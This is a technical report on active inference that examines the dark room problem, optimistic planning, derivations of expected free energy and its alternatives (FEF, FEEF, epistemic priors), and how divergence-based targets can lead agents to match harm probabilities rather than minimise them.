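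### The dark room

If experience can erase an agent's bias toward preferred outcomes, the agent comes to prefer whatever it has learned to expect. Critics call this worry the *dark room problem*. An organism that only minimises surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing surprising happens in it, but real animals explore, play and look for food.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the dark-room objection in the form of a three-way dialogue. Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher. The physicist answers that surprise depends on the model as well as on the sensory input. In a dark room the input hardly varies, so its entropy is low. But an animal whose model predicts light, food and company gives darkness a low probability and finds it very surprising.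 A dark room is unsurprising only to an organism that evolution or development has fitted to live in one, such as a cave animal. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* repeats this answer and describes the problem as a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

Preferences are kept apart from predictions so that a long stay in the dark cannot overwrite them. Suppose an agent judges rooms only by their probability under its model, which it estimates by counting. It starts with counts of 19 lit rooms and one dark room. Darkness then has a probability of 0.05 and a surprise of 3.0 nats, compared with 0.05 nats for light, so the agent would leave a dark room at once. If it is instead locked in the dark for 100 steps, and each step adds one to the dark count, the probability of darkness rises to 0.84 and its surprise falls to 0.17 nats, while the surprise of light rises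 to 1.84 nats. The agent then stays inside when the door opens, as it would have after only 19 steps.

With a separate target of 0.95 for light and 0.05 for darkness, the agent learns over the 100 steps that staying means darkness, but its preferences don't change. The risk of staying remains 3.0 nats and the risk of leaving 0.05 nats, so the agent leaves when the door opens. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* draws a similar contrast between agents without preferences, which minimise free energy best by modelling their surroundings best, and agents with preferences, which must also reach the outcomes they prefer. The paper describes expected free energy as providing an elegant solution to the dark room problem.

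For a theory of organisms, this leaves open where the expectations or preferences come from. The theorist already raises this problem in the 2012 conversation. He imagines four robots that film football matches and minimise surprise, each with its own way of assigning probabilities. A blob of pink pixels appears in their view. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper image. Another does nothing, because under its model blobs are the least surprising thing it could see. A third wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern fits its model best. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four minimise surprise, so none of these behaviours can be predicted from that principle alone.

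In Friston, Thornton and Clark's exchange, the physicist argues that selection picks out the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. The philosopher objects that many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way, so the environment does not single out one best inhabitant. The physicist accepts that it is a truism that organisms minimize surprise, but says the theory's explanatory power lies in its account of how they do so, for instance through perception.

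In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone renewed the criticism, aiming it at predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. They point out that hunger alone does not drive a predictor out of the room, because someone lying in the dark can accurately predict that hunger will grow until it ends in death. The answer that people predict they will not stay in dark rooms does solve the problem, but Sun and Firestone find it unsatisfactory. It may be false if it is a claim about real predictions, since it is doubtful that people predict such things about themselves, and it is trivially true if any behaviour can count as evidence of a matching self-prediction. They compare it to B. F. Skinner's explanation that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

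Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply in *Curious Inferences* that agents leave dark rooms to learn. To minimise prediction error over a long period, an agent has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if its errors rise for a while. Expected free energy includes an information gain term that rewards this, and it makes testable predictions about behaviour such as eye movements.

Curiosity is only part of an answer, because the value of information falls as the agent learns. An agent that already knows the outside world well has little to gain from going back to it. In their rejoinder *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song or reread a poem they know, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. Such people can expect little long-term improvement in their predictions. A separate target accommodates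 these cases, because an agent can prefer an outcome it already understands completely, but the target does not explain why the agent has that preference.

*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as a cluster of related concerns. Two of them are whether an agent has a motive to stay in the room and where its preferences come from. A fixed target that gives darkness a low probability removes the motive. In an artificial agent, the target's origin needs no explanation because the designer wrote it. A theory of animals and people that uses such a target leaves its origin to evolution, development and culture, so the theory needs independent evidence about what an organism prefers before it can predict what the organism will do.

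### Optimistic planning

A different fault appears when an outcome depends on chance. Suppose that an action succeeds 10% of the time, and that the agent strongly prefers success, with a target of 0.99 for success and 0.01 for failure. If the agent lets this preference alter its belief about what the action does, it multiplies the two sets of probabilities:

- success: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099
- failure: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

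After dividing by their sum, 0.108, the agent believes that the action will succeed with probability 0.92, but the action still fails nine times in ten. The preference has multiplied the true odds of success, 1 to 9, by 99, giving 11 to 1. The action's risk, measured against the target, drops from 3.82 nats to 0.11.

This error can also reverse a choice. Imagine three outcomes, with a target of 0.90 for a triumph, 0.09 for a modest success and 0.01 for a failure. A gamble brings triumph 10% of the time and failure otherwise, and a safe action always brings the modest success. A planner that keeps its beliefs about the actions fixed pays the average of −ln C over the true probabilities. This is 4.16 nats for the gamble and 2.41 for the safe action, so it plays safe. (Neither figure includes a value for information.)

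A planner that treats the outcome as one more unknown to infer, with the preference as evidence, can instead choose whichever belief about the outcome gives the lowest free energy. An action's lowest free energy is −ln Σ P(o) C(o), which uses the logarithm of an average instead of the average of a logarithm. For the safe action this is still 2.41 nats, because its outcome is certain. For the gamble, the sum is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, which gives 2.31 nats, so the planner gambles. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so this kind of inference can make a risky action look better than it is but never worse. If the results of every action are certain, the two methods give the same result.

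Nuijten and de Vries face this problem because they plan by inference. They multiply the agent's generative model by its preferences over observations and search for the plan that minimises a modified variational free energy. If beliefs about transitions were free to change during that search, they explain, the agent would become optimistic and favour plans that rely on luck to reach its goal. They therefore hold the transition and observation probabilities at the values in the agent's learned model. They also fix the agent's beliefs about its present state and the model's parameters until new data arrive, which leaves only the choice of actions free. They impose these limits because noise in the environment is something that the agent "can neither control nor infer by planning".

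With these factors fixed, the quantity that planning minimizes reduces to the expected negative log preference minus the information the agent expects to gain about its model. The preferences and the model appear in the same formula, but the preferences cannot change what the agent believes its actions will do. The agent avoids optimism because planning cannot revise the fixed factors, and writing the preferences as a separate factor would not have been enough to prevent it.

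The resulting agent started from scratch and, in its tenth episode, kept a pendulum upright in 75% of the steps and a pole on a moving cart upright in 89%, more than any of the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. Those methods differ from it in several ways, so the scores do not show how much the fixed transitions contributed, and the argument for fixing them is mathematical.

The usual form of expected free energy provides the same protection more simply, because the agent's forecast doesn't depend on the target. If the agent predicts that an action will succeed 10% of the time, the risk term uses 10%, however strongly the agent prefers success. The prediction can still be wrong, but more experience will correct that kind of error.

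### Are preferences beliefs or desires?

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. Active inference represents both as probability distributions, and its supporters disagree about whether the distinction still holds.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that beliefs and desires do not differ in essence. In their view, an organism's predictions have to be optimistic, because an animal that expects adequate blood sugar even in a famine will keep looking for food. The more precision a prediction has, meaning the confidence the brain gives it, the more it acts like a goal. Some predictions about the body are innate and very precise, while others gain precision through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker,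 a social or political expectation temporarily outweighs the expectation of being fed. If a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics finds that she is not, she revises the prediction, and what had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief.

They also respond to the charge of emptiness by arguing that explaining a donation to charity by a desire to be charitable is hardly informative either, and that traditional accounts tend to assume a fixed list of goals. A theory with a single kind of state could describe how people acquire and lose goals with the same learning rules that govern their other expectations. They propose that the agent also learns, as part of its model, whether to act on an error or revise its prediction.

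Sun and Firestone answer that appealing to optimism reintroduces desires, because a prediction is optimistic only if it concerns something the agent wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation and another person's a feast with friends, because they want different things. The philosopher Klein complains in *Predictive Processing* (2020) that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", which makes ordinary motivation hard to explain.

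Sun and Firestone's most telling examples are predictions that people hope will prove false. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, and asks friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions worked as goals, this one would lead the person to drink more. Similarly, someone who expects a stock-market crash doesn't try to cause one. Supporters of the single-state view could reply that such predictions have too little precision to drive action, but they would then need a way to measure precision that doesn't depend on whether the person acts.

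Suppose an agent with a separate target is planning the evening out, and its target probability of drinking too much is 0.1. If it predicts a probability of 0.7 when it goes alone and 0.2 when it asks friends for help, the risks are 1.03 and 0.04 nats, so it asks for help. Because the prediction and the target are different distributions, the agent can predict that it will probably drink too much under one plan and still act to avoid that result.

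In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) accept this division, arguing that active inference preserves the classical distinction between belief and desire. They describe the agent's posterior distribution over hidden states as belief-like and its prior preferences as desire-like. An agent can believe that it is in one state while desiring an outcome that has not yet happened, and it acts because of this gap. Friston is an author of both this paper and *Controlled Optimism*, so the disagreement is not simply between supporters and critics of active inference.

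In the discrete models described so far, the target is better read as a desire than as a belief. When the lamp agent sees a red light, it revises its forecasts, as it should revise beliefs, but it does not revise its target, even though the target is called a "prior". The biased models are closer to Van de Cruys and colleagues' account, because they use a single distribution for both prediction and preference. Which way brains work is an empirical question that the mathematics does not settle, since it can express both.

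The distinction between preferences and predictions can also blur in artificial agents that learn their preferences. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn which outcomes they can achieve and adopt those outcomes as their target. The target then changes with the evidence, as a belief does, and the agent settles into a niche that an outside observer may find odd, sometimes one with as little reward as possible. An agent that learned its target this way while locked in a dark room could come to prefer the dark, even though its target and its predictions were separate components.

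## Does expected free energy follow from a deeper principle?

This report has so far treated the formula for expected free energy as a definition. Many papers on active inference instead present it as a consequence of the *free energy principle*, Friston's claim that living things behave as if they were minimising variational free energy. If the formula does follow from that principle, the information term that makes an agent curious needs no separate justification; otherwise, including it is the modeller's choice.

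### Minimise now, therefore minimise later

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reconstruct the usual justification, an argument by contradiction from earlier papers by Friston, Parr and others. An agent's prior over policies drives its actions. According to the free energy principle, everything about the agent changes to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its policy. If the prior favoured policies that lead to high free energy, the agent would act on them and fail to minimise free energy, which contradicts the principle. The only consistent prior therefore favours policies that minimise future free energy. Since the agent does not yet know what it will observe, it has to minimise an expected value.

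Even if every step of the argument is sound, it does not supply a formula for expected free energy. Variational free energy depends on an observation the agent has already made. It can be rewritten for future observations in more than one way, and the choice determines whether the agent seeks information.

### The sign that differs

Millidge and colleagues ask two things of a natural extension. Like variational free energy, it should compare the agent's belief after an observation with its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. They meet both demands by keeping the original terms and averaging over predicted observations, and they call the result the *free energy of the future*, or FEF. Next to expected free energy it looks like this:

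FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under policy π, and P̃ is a biased copy of its model with the preferences built in. The formulas differ only in their first term. FEF has the belief the agent will hold after the observation, and G has the belief it holds before. Millidge and colleagues then split each into two parts:

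FEF(π) = −E[ln P̃(o | s)] + information gain

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain

The agent minimises whichever quantity it uses, so information gain counts against a policy under FEF and in its favour under G. FEF inherits the plus sign from variational free energy, the quantity minimised in perception, which penalises moving away from the prior belief. This penalty is sensible once the data are in, because it stops the agent from revising its beliefs more than the data warrant. But an agent that is still choosing which data to collect can avoid the penalty by choosing observations from which it learns nothing. Subtracting the information gain from FEF gives G exactly, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in G is there "by construction".

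Their second complaint is that a low G does not guarantee a low expected surprise, −E[ln C(o)]. FEF is never lower than the expected surprise, so an agent that lowers FEF also limits how far its observations can stray from its preferences. If the agent's posterior is accurate, G is never higher than the expected surprise, so lowering G sets no such limit. In the earlier lamp example, the coin flip between a green and a red lamp had a G of 0.223 nats but an expected surprise of 0.916 nats.

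The penalty on information is less general than it appears from the split formulas, which divide the biased model in different ways. The FEF line contains a biased likelihood, and the G line contains a target over observations. If both use the same biased model, C(o) × Q(s | o), and the posterior is exact, FEF reduces to −E[ln C(o)], which neither rewards nor penalises information. If the preferences concern hidden states instead, FEF equals the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted observations, and the penalty applies. FEF gives the agent no reason to look for information in either case, which is enough to support the objection that extending free energy into the future does not by itself make an agent curious.

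### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose to start elsewhere, from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts resemble what it desires. The *free energy of the expected future*, or FEEF, is the KL divergence between an accurate model and a biased one:

FEEF(π) = KL[Q(o, s | π) ‖ P̃(o, s)] = Σ Q(s | π) KL[Q(o | s) ‖ C(o)] − information gain

In FEEF, the information term has the sign that favours exploration, and nobody added it by hand. FEEF also becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, because no uncertainty about the observation remains. An agent could therefore use one objective for both perception and planning, which is not possible with G.

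FEEF equals G minus the ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues describe the absence of the ambiguity penalty as an additional exploratory drive. They expect agents that use FEEF to seek information exactly as agents that use G do, but the lamp example suggests otherwise. The table shows the scores for the example's four policies, the last of which leads to a lamp that is green at random half the time. The target probability of green is again 0.8, and the biased model is C(o) × Q(s | o).

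| | 80% green | Informative coin flip | Certain green | Random lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEF | 0.500 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| G | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| FEEF | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The agent can learn which state it is in from the flip but not from the random lamp. G scores the two differently, but FEEF, despite its cleaner derivation, scores them the same. With an exact posterior and this biased model, FEEF equals the risk, which depends on the colours the agent expects to see and not on what it can learn from them. The formula for FEEF still contains an information term, but the random lamp's lower divergence from the target offsets its lack of information.

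### Perception and action as one divergence

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, make a similar divergence the basis of a general scheme. They collect everything the agent senses into x and everything else into z, which can include beliefs about hidden states, model parameters, actions or longer-lasting skills. The agent then minimises

KL[P(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)]

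P, the *actual distribution*, describes how inputs and internal variables turn out. The target τ is broader than the target C because it serves as both the agent's model and its preferences. Perception reduces the divergence by changing the agent's beliefs to fit its inputs, and action reduces it by changing the inputs.

For inputs that have already arrived, the divergence gives the variational free energy. Ordinary Bayesian inference assumes that future inputs will follow the model, so their divergence is zero and they drop out of the calculation. Hafner and colleagues point out that an agent that can influence its inputs cannot assume this, because it would then have no reason to intervene. Keeping future inputs in the calculation adds two terms, one for bringing them close to the preferred inputs and one for the information they carry about z.

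The second term, the information term, disappears if the target τ treats inputs and internal variables as independent. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, has such a target and explores only by varying its actions. If τ links inputs to hidden states or parameters, the agent seeks information about those states or parameters. If τ links inputs to actions, the agent seeks influence over its surroundings, which researchers call *empowerment*. Curiosity therefore follows from the scheme only after a designer has chosen which variables the agent represents and how the target links them to its inputs.

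The scheme does not single out G either. Hafner and colleagues write in an appendix that their divergence differs from expected free energy by the entropy of the inputs. But their expression for expected free energy contains the belief after the input, so it corresponds to the FEF of Millidge and colleagues. The standard G differs from the divergence by the ambiguity. Hafner and colleagues also acknowledge that divergence minimisation can trivially describe any system that has settled down, by taking the system's actual distribution as its target. This generality makes the scheme useful for comparing objectives, but it also means that no behaviour could count as evidence for it. Friston and Parr co-wrote the paper, so critics are not the only people who have looked for alternatives.

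### A defence from physics

Friston and several co-authors started instead from physics in 2023. They treat an organism and its surroundings as a system whose states change under regular forces and random fluctuations, and which keeps returning to a characteristic range of states. The long-run distribution over that range, called the steady state, takes the place of the target distribution. They find that if random fluctuations in the organism's own states are negligible, courses of action with lower expected free energy are more probable. On this account, G describes how such systems behave, and the information term doesn't have to be added separately.

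A simplified discrete version shows where the condition enters. For any joint distribution p over world states s, observations o and actions a, with averages taken over p(o, s | a):

−ln p(a) = E[ln p(s | a) − ln p(o, s)] + E[ln p(o | s, a) − ln p(a | o, s)]

The first average is expected free energy, G, with p(o, s) as the biased model. The second is zero if chance plays no part in what the organism senses or does, because both probabilities inside it are then one. The ambiguity is also zero in that case, so G and FEEF agree. If the senses are noisy but the actions are still fully determined, the second average equals minus the ambiguity, and the total is the divergence of p(o, s | a) from p(o, s), which has the form of FEEF. So in this simplified version, the argument cannot favour G over FEEF when chance plays no part, and it favours FEEF when the senses are noisy.

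The lamp agent does not meet the condition, since its lamp shows red 10% of the time when the machine is working. Its target also comes from a designer, not from the long-run distribution of an existing system. Millidge and colleagues raise a related doubt about earlier steady-state arguments, which derive G from a quantity called the Gibbs free energy. Those arguments still need a reason why an agent should minimise that quantity.

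### Adding epistemic priors to the model

The newest answer comes from de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), they object that existing planners compute G and then search for good policies with hand-designed procedures such as tree search. They argue that if all cognition minimises variational free energy, planning should too, so they keep that objective and change the model. In June 2026, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries published a reworked version under the same title, with more careful assumptions and with experiments.

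Their proposition starts from a generative model p(o, s, θ, π) of future observations, states, model parameters θ and plans π. It multiplies this model by a preference prior C(s) over future states and by three *epistemic priors*:

- ε(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s | π)]), which favours plans that leave many future states open
- ε(s) ∝ exp(−E[H[q(o | s, θ)]]), averaged over q(θ | s), which favours states with predictable observations
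- ε(o, s) ∝ exp(KL[q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)]), which favours observations that teach the agent about the parameters

Assume also that the agent's belief factorises as q(o, θ | s) q(s | π) q(π). The variational free energy of the enlarged model is then

F[q] = Σ q(π) G(π) + E[ln q(o, s, θ, π) − ln p(o, s, θ, π)] + constant

The first term is the average expected free energy of the plans. The second is the *complexity*, which measures how far the agent's beliefs differ from its original model. Minimising F gives each plan a probability proportional to p(π) exp(−G(π) − complexity of π). This is similar to the softmax rule that active inference agents already use.

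The proof mostly consists of adding up the terms that four priors contribute to the free energy. Free energy contains minus the logarithm of every factor in the model, so the preference prior contributes −E[ln C(s)]. The prior on plans contributes −H[q(s | π)], and these two terms sum to the risk over states. The prior on states adds the ambiguity, and the last prior subtracts the novelty. The total is the expected free energy, G.

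The information terms in the proposition therefore come from the choice of priors. The April 2025 version describes G as arising "naturally" from free energy minimisation, while the 2026 version states more openly that the priors were constructed so that G would appear. The same method works for any cost J, since multiplying a model by exp(−J) adds J to its free energy. Reversing the sign in the exponent of the last prior would produce an agent that avoids learning about its parameters, and the variational inference would be just as valid.

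These factors are also unusual as priors because they depend on the belief q that the agent is trying to find, whereas an ordinary prior stays the same during inference. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) concludes that G is not a variational free energy for any fixed model, because it contains the agent's own conditional beliefs inside the logarithm.

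The proposition does provide a practical way to plan with G using standard optimisation methods. Nuijten and colleagues compared three objectives. One had only the preference prior, another added a correction against optimistic planning, and the last had the preference and epistemic priors. In 200 runs of a T-maze, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and reached the food. The other two never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. In a locked-door task too large for the standard implementations of expected free energy, the epistemic priors made no difference because the key and door came into view as the agent moved around. The agent with these priors and the agent with only the correction both succeeded in 89% of runs. The experiments show that epistemic priors produce information-seeking when a task calls for it, but they do not test whether the free energy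 principle requires those priors.

### What the follow-ups add

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, June 2026) makes the choice explicit by replacing the epistemic priors with entropies added directly to the free energy. The methods it compares can all start from the same model and preferences. With no added entropies, the agent performs ordinary inference and can fall into the optimism described earlier. Adding the entropy of its actions in each state corrects this and yields ordinary maximisation of expected reward. Full planning with G needs this correction as well as the entropies for information and risk. On this account, only the choice of entropies distinguishes active inference, a position that *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had already sketched.

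*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, from July 2026, distinguishes seeking information from being able to use it. It tests agents in a maze where a cue reveals which of two locations holds the full reward. After reading the cue, the agent restarts from a random place, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. An agent with epistemic priors visited the cue in all 100 runs and reached the right location in 98. A second agent had the same priors, but its plans could not make later actions depend on later states. It also visited the cue every time, but reached the right location only once. An agent without epistemic priors, whose plans could depend on later states, never visited the cue and succeeded in 44 runs. The priors lead the agent to gather information, but how much it benefits depends on how it represents its own future choices.

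Waldeck's October 2026 paper extends the method to agents that must learn the likelihood matrix or the transition matrices. The usual shortcut for such learning treats beliefs about the parameters as independent of imagined observations. Imagined observations then cannot change those beliefs, so the novelty is exactly zero, and the approximation can remove the curiosity that a designer included in the objective. Waldeck avoids this by giving each future step its own copy of the parameters, held at the agent's current belief. As a result, the novelty of a repeated visit does not shrink within a plan, although it does when the agent replans.

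In one maze, a short route runs through fog, where observations are unreliable, and a longer route lets the agent see where it is. The agent had to learn which places were foggy. With the full objective it reached the goal in about 96 of 100 episodes, compared with 81 for an agent that planned from preferences alone. When Waldeck removed the novelty terms but kept the ambiguity penalty, the agent never reached the goal. Every unvisited place looked maximally ambiguous and nothing rewarded the agent for learning more, so it spent all 500 episodes across five repetitions bumping into the wall beside the start. Waldeck notes that the full objective has an advantage only when the agent can survive exploring, the unknown region is small, and knowledge changes the best route.

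### Consequence or design decision

If G followed from a principle that every agent must obey, one nat of information gain would always count as much as one nat of preference for outcomes. Suppose instead that a designer multiplies the information gain by a weight w. In the lamp example, certain green still scores 0.223, and the informative flip scores 0.916 − 0.693w, so they tie at w = 1. With the same target, the agent takes the certain green light at w = 0.5, where the flip scores 0.570, and chooses the flip at w = 1.5, where it scores −0.123.

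The derivations so far do not determine w for an artificial agent, so the designer has to choose it. The natural extension of free energy does not reward information, the general scheme makes the reward for information depend on the target, and the epistemic priors assume that reward. The designer therefore has to justify the agent's curiosity by how it helps with the task, as with an exploration bonus in reinforcement learning, and should report its weight along with the target.

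For organisms, the value of w has to be found by experiment, for example by measuring how much reward people give up for information they cannot use. A value far from 1 would count against G as a description of their choices, but it would not count against the free energy principle unless the physics-based derivation applies to organisms.

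## Does the agent seek the best outcome or reproduce the target's proportions?

A designer who gives a safe outcome a target probability of 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1 might mean that the agent should make the safe outcome as likely as possible. The same target could also mean that the agent should cause harm one time in ten. Expected free energy can produce either behaviour, depending on where the uncertainty about the outcome comes from and how strongly the target favours the best outcome.

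### Two objectives that differ by an entropy

In their 2021 paper on exploration, Millidge and colleagues divide the objectives that an agent can pursue into two kinds. An agent with an *evidence objective* maximises the expected log probability of its outcomes under the target, Σ Q(o) ln C(o), which is the pragmatic value in the second form of G. An agent with a *divergence objective* minimises KL[Q(o) ‖ C(o)], which is the risk. Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence shows how the two are related:

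KL[Q ‖ C] = Σ Q(o) ln Q(o) − Σ Q(o) ln C(o) = −H[Q] − Σ Q(o) ln C(o)

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the expected log target plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. The evidence agent maximises only the expected log target, so it does best by putting all its probability on the outcome with the highest target probability. The divergence agent also gains a nat for every nat of entropy, so it does best when its predicted outcomes have the target's proportions.

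Millidge and colleagues illustrate this with a target made of two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a variance of 1 and the other centred on 4 with a variance of 0.4. They adjusted a predicted distribution of the same form to optimise each objective. The prediction became an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, while under the divergence objective it reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The simulation let the predicted distribution take any mean and variance, whereas a real agent has to choose among the distributions that its actions can produce.

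They also overstate the difference when they describe the evidence agent as trying to keep its possible futures narrow. The expected log target is an average, so two policies with the same average tie even if one has far more entropy. If all the available policies have the same outcome entropy, the two objectives rank them identically. Hafner and colleagues point out that this happens in deterministic environments and in ones with the same noise everywhere.

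With exact inference and a target over observations, the two objectives match the free energy of the future and the free energy of the expected future described earlier. G lies between them because it rewards the part of the outcome entropy that is information gain but not the part that is ambiguity. If all the uncertainty is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state, the information gain is zero and G is an evidence objective. This is why the lamp agent ranked a lamp that matched its target below one that was certain to be green. If the agent sees the state directly, the ambiguity is zero and G is a divergence objective.

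Millidge and colleagues expect G to become the evidence objective as an agent learns, because the agent has less left to find out. They assume that the world is ultimately deterministic. If the next state is random, even an agent that knows the exact probabilities can't predict it with certainty, so observing it still provides information. The agent's information gain therefore stays above zero, and it keeps matching the target.

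### How a tolerance becomes a quota

Suppose the designer wrote 0.9 and 0.1 as a tolerance, meaning that a 10% chance of harm is acceptable if the agent cannot avoid it. The agent sees the state directly, so G equals the divergence. It can choose among policies with different chances of harm:

| Chance of harm | Divergence (lower is better) | Expected log target (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
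| 0% | 0.105 | −0.105 |
| 1% | 0.071 | −0.127 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.325 |
| 25% | 0.092 | −0.655 |
| 30% | 0.154 | −0.765 |

The evidence agent picks the policy that is certain to be safe. The divergence agent picks the policy with a 10% chance of harm, because that policy's forecast equals the target. It even prefers a 25% chance of harm to none, and it favors the safe policy only when the alternative's chance of harm exceeds about 26%. When the target probability of harm is small, the break-even point is about e (2.7) times the target, so with a target of 0.01 the divergence agent prefers a risk of up to about 2.7% to no risk.

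The designer meant 10% as an upper limit, but the agent treats it as a target to match. A probability distribution cannot express an upper limit because it assigns each outcome a single probability, and the KL divergence penalises a forecast for being above or below it.

The uncertainty can also come from the agent's ignorance. If the agent gives an untested plan a 90% chance of being safe, that plan has a risk of zero, while a plan it knows to be safe has a risk of 0.105.

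The preference for the gamble depends on having a policy with an uncertain outcome. If one policy is certain to be safe and the other is certain to cause harm, they score 0.105 and 2.303, and an agent that always takes the lower-scoring policy is always safe. But some agents draw their policy at random from the softmax. With a precision of 1, the weights are e^(−0.105) = 0.9 and e^(−2.303) = 0.1, so such an agent chooses harm 10% of the time, the same proportion as in the target. Raising the precision to 4 cuts this to about 0.015%. High precision therefore nearly removes the problem for an agent with only these two policies, but makes it worse if a gamble with a 10% chance of harm is also available, because the agent then chooses the gamble more consistently.

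The score also depends on what the agent believes about each time step, not on how often harm has already happened. After a hundred safe steps, the agent has no shortfall of harm to make up. If it keeps choosing the 10% gamble, harm will occur in about a tenth of the steps only because those are the gamble's odds, and the chance of at least one harmful outcome in ten steps is 65%.

Scoring each step separately and adding the results can hide how risk is spread across steps. Suppose the target gives harm a 10% probability at each step, and a policy has a 10% chance of causing harm at both of two steps and a 90% chance of causing none. Each step matches the target, so the total is zero. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) defines G by comparing whole sequences of states with the target, and treats the sum over steps as an approximation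 that takes less computation. Under that definition, this policy scores 0.325 and two surely safe steps score 0.211, so the agent chooses the safe steps. But two independent 10% risks of harm still score zero, so the agent prefers them to certain safety even when it compares whole sequences.

### Do people match probabilities?

The same distinction might explain an old puzzle about human choice. In a typical experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two buttons, one that wins on 70% of trials and one that wins on 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, but many participants seem to press each button about as often as it wins, a pattern called *probability matching*. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* calculates that matching wins on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of trials.

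Millidge and colleagues argue that matching need not be irrational, because a divergence objective produces this behaviour. Matching loses some reward in a simple, stable task, but they suggest that the extra exploration could help in a changing environment with hidden structure to learn. They leave testing this to future experiments.

Their account needs a further assumption about the target. Suppose the outcomes are winning and losing, and the two buttons pay on 90% and 10% of trials. If a participant's target probability of winning is 0.9, they should press the better button every time, because that produces wins at the target rate. To press it on only 90% of trials, they would need a target of 0.82, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But with that target and buttons that pay on 70% and 30% of trials, they should always press the better one, because even then they would win only 70% of the time,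 which is below the target. No single target for winning produces matching in both tasks. A target over button presses would produce matching in both if it equalled each button's share of the wins, but it would then contain the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

Researchers also disagree about how common matching is and what causes it. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, had participants guess the outcomes of a two-way lottery for real money and found strong evidence of matching. How much participants randomised varied between individuals and changed with the payoffs, as evolutionary models of matching predict. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, which covers humans and other primates, takes the opposite view in its title and distinguishes matching from *over-matching*, in which people choose the better option more often than it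 pays off, but not every time. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching mainly to exploration and the influence of recent trials, neither of which requires a divergence objective.

*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tests for the entropy term more directly. People made a simple choice between two options. A model in which they also value entropy over outcomes, and so keep their options open, explained their choices better than one in which they only maximise utility. This supports the idea that people place some value on entropy, though they could value variety without aiming for fixed proportions.

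### Turning rewards into a target

Designers often start with a reward function and convert it into a target, usually by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Millidge and colleagues print this rule as e^(−r)/Z, where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The minus sign is an error, since they write that the outcome with the largest reward is the most desired. With rewards of 0 and 1, the printed formula gives a probability of 0.73 to the unrewarded outcome and 0.27 to the rewarded one, so an agent built from it would seek the lowest reward.

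The error appears in two places in their paper, and it may come from physics, where the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−energy) and reward plays the part of negative energy. Hafner and colleagues print the correct form, e^r/Z. Da Costa and colleagues add a parameter β, which sets how strongly the agent cares about reward:

C(s) = e^(βR(s)) / Σ e^(βR(s′))

If safety has a reward of 1 and harm a reward of 0, the target of 0.9 and 0.1 corresponds to β = ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 4.6, the target probability of harm is 0.01. When the agent sees the state directly, substituting this target into G gives

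G = −β E[R] − H[Q(s)] + constant

The agent therefore maximises β times its expected reward plus the entropy of its future states. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, the action sequence with the lowest G is also one with the highest expected reward. Entropy then matters only when sequences tie on expected reward, in which case the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy over future states. The result extends to agents that cannot see the state directly if they know the transition probabilities and infer the state exactly. These agents break ties by choosing the sequence with the highest value of entropy over future states minus ambiguity.

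The formula also determines how low the target probability of harm must be for the agent to refuse a given risk. Compared with certain safety, a 10% chance of harm lowers the agent's reward by 0.1β and adds 0.325 nats of entropy. The two balance at β = 3.25, where the target probability of harm is 0.037, so the designer must set the target below that for the agent to refuse a 10% risk. For the agent to refuse a risk of one in a thousand, β has to exceed 7.9, which puts the target probability of harm below 0.0004.

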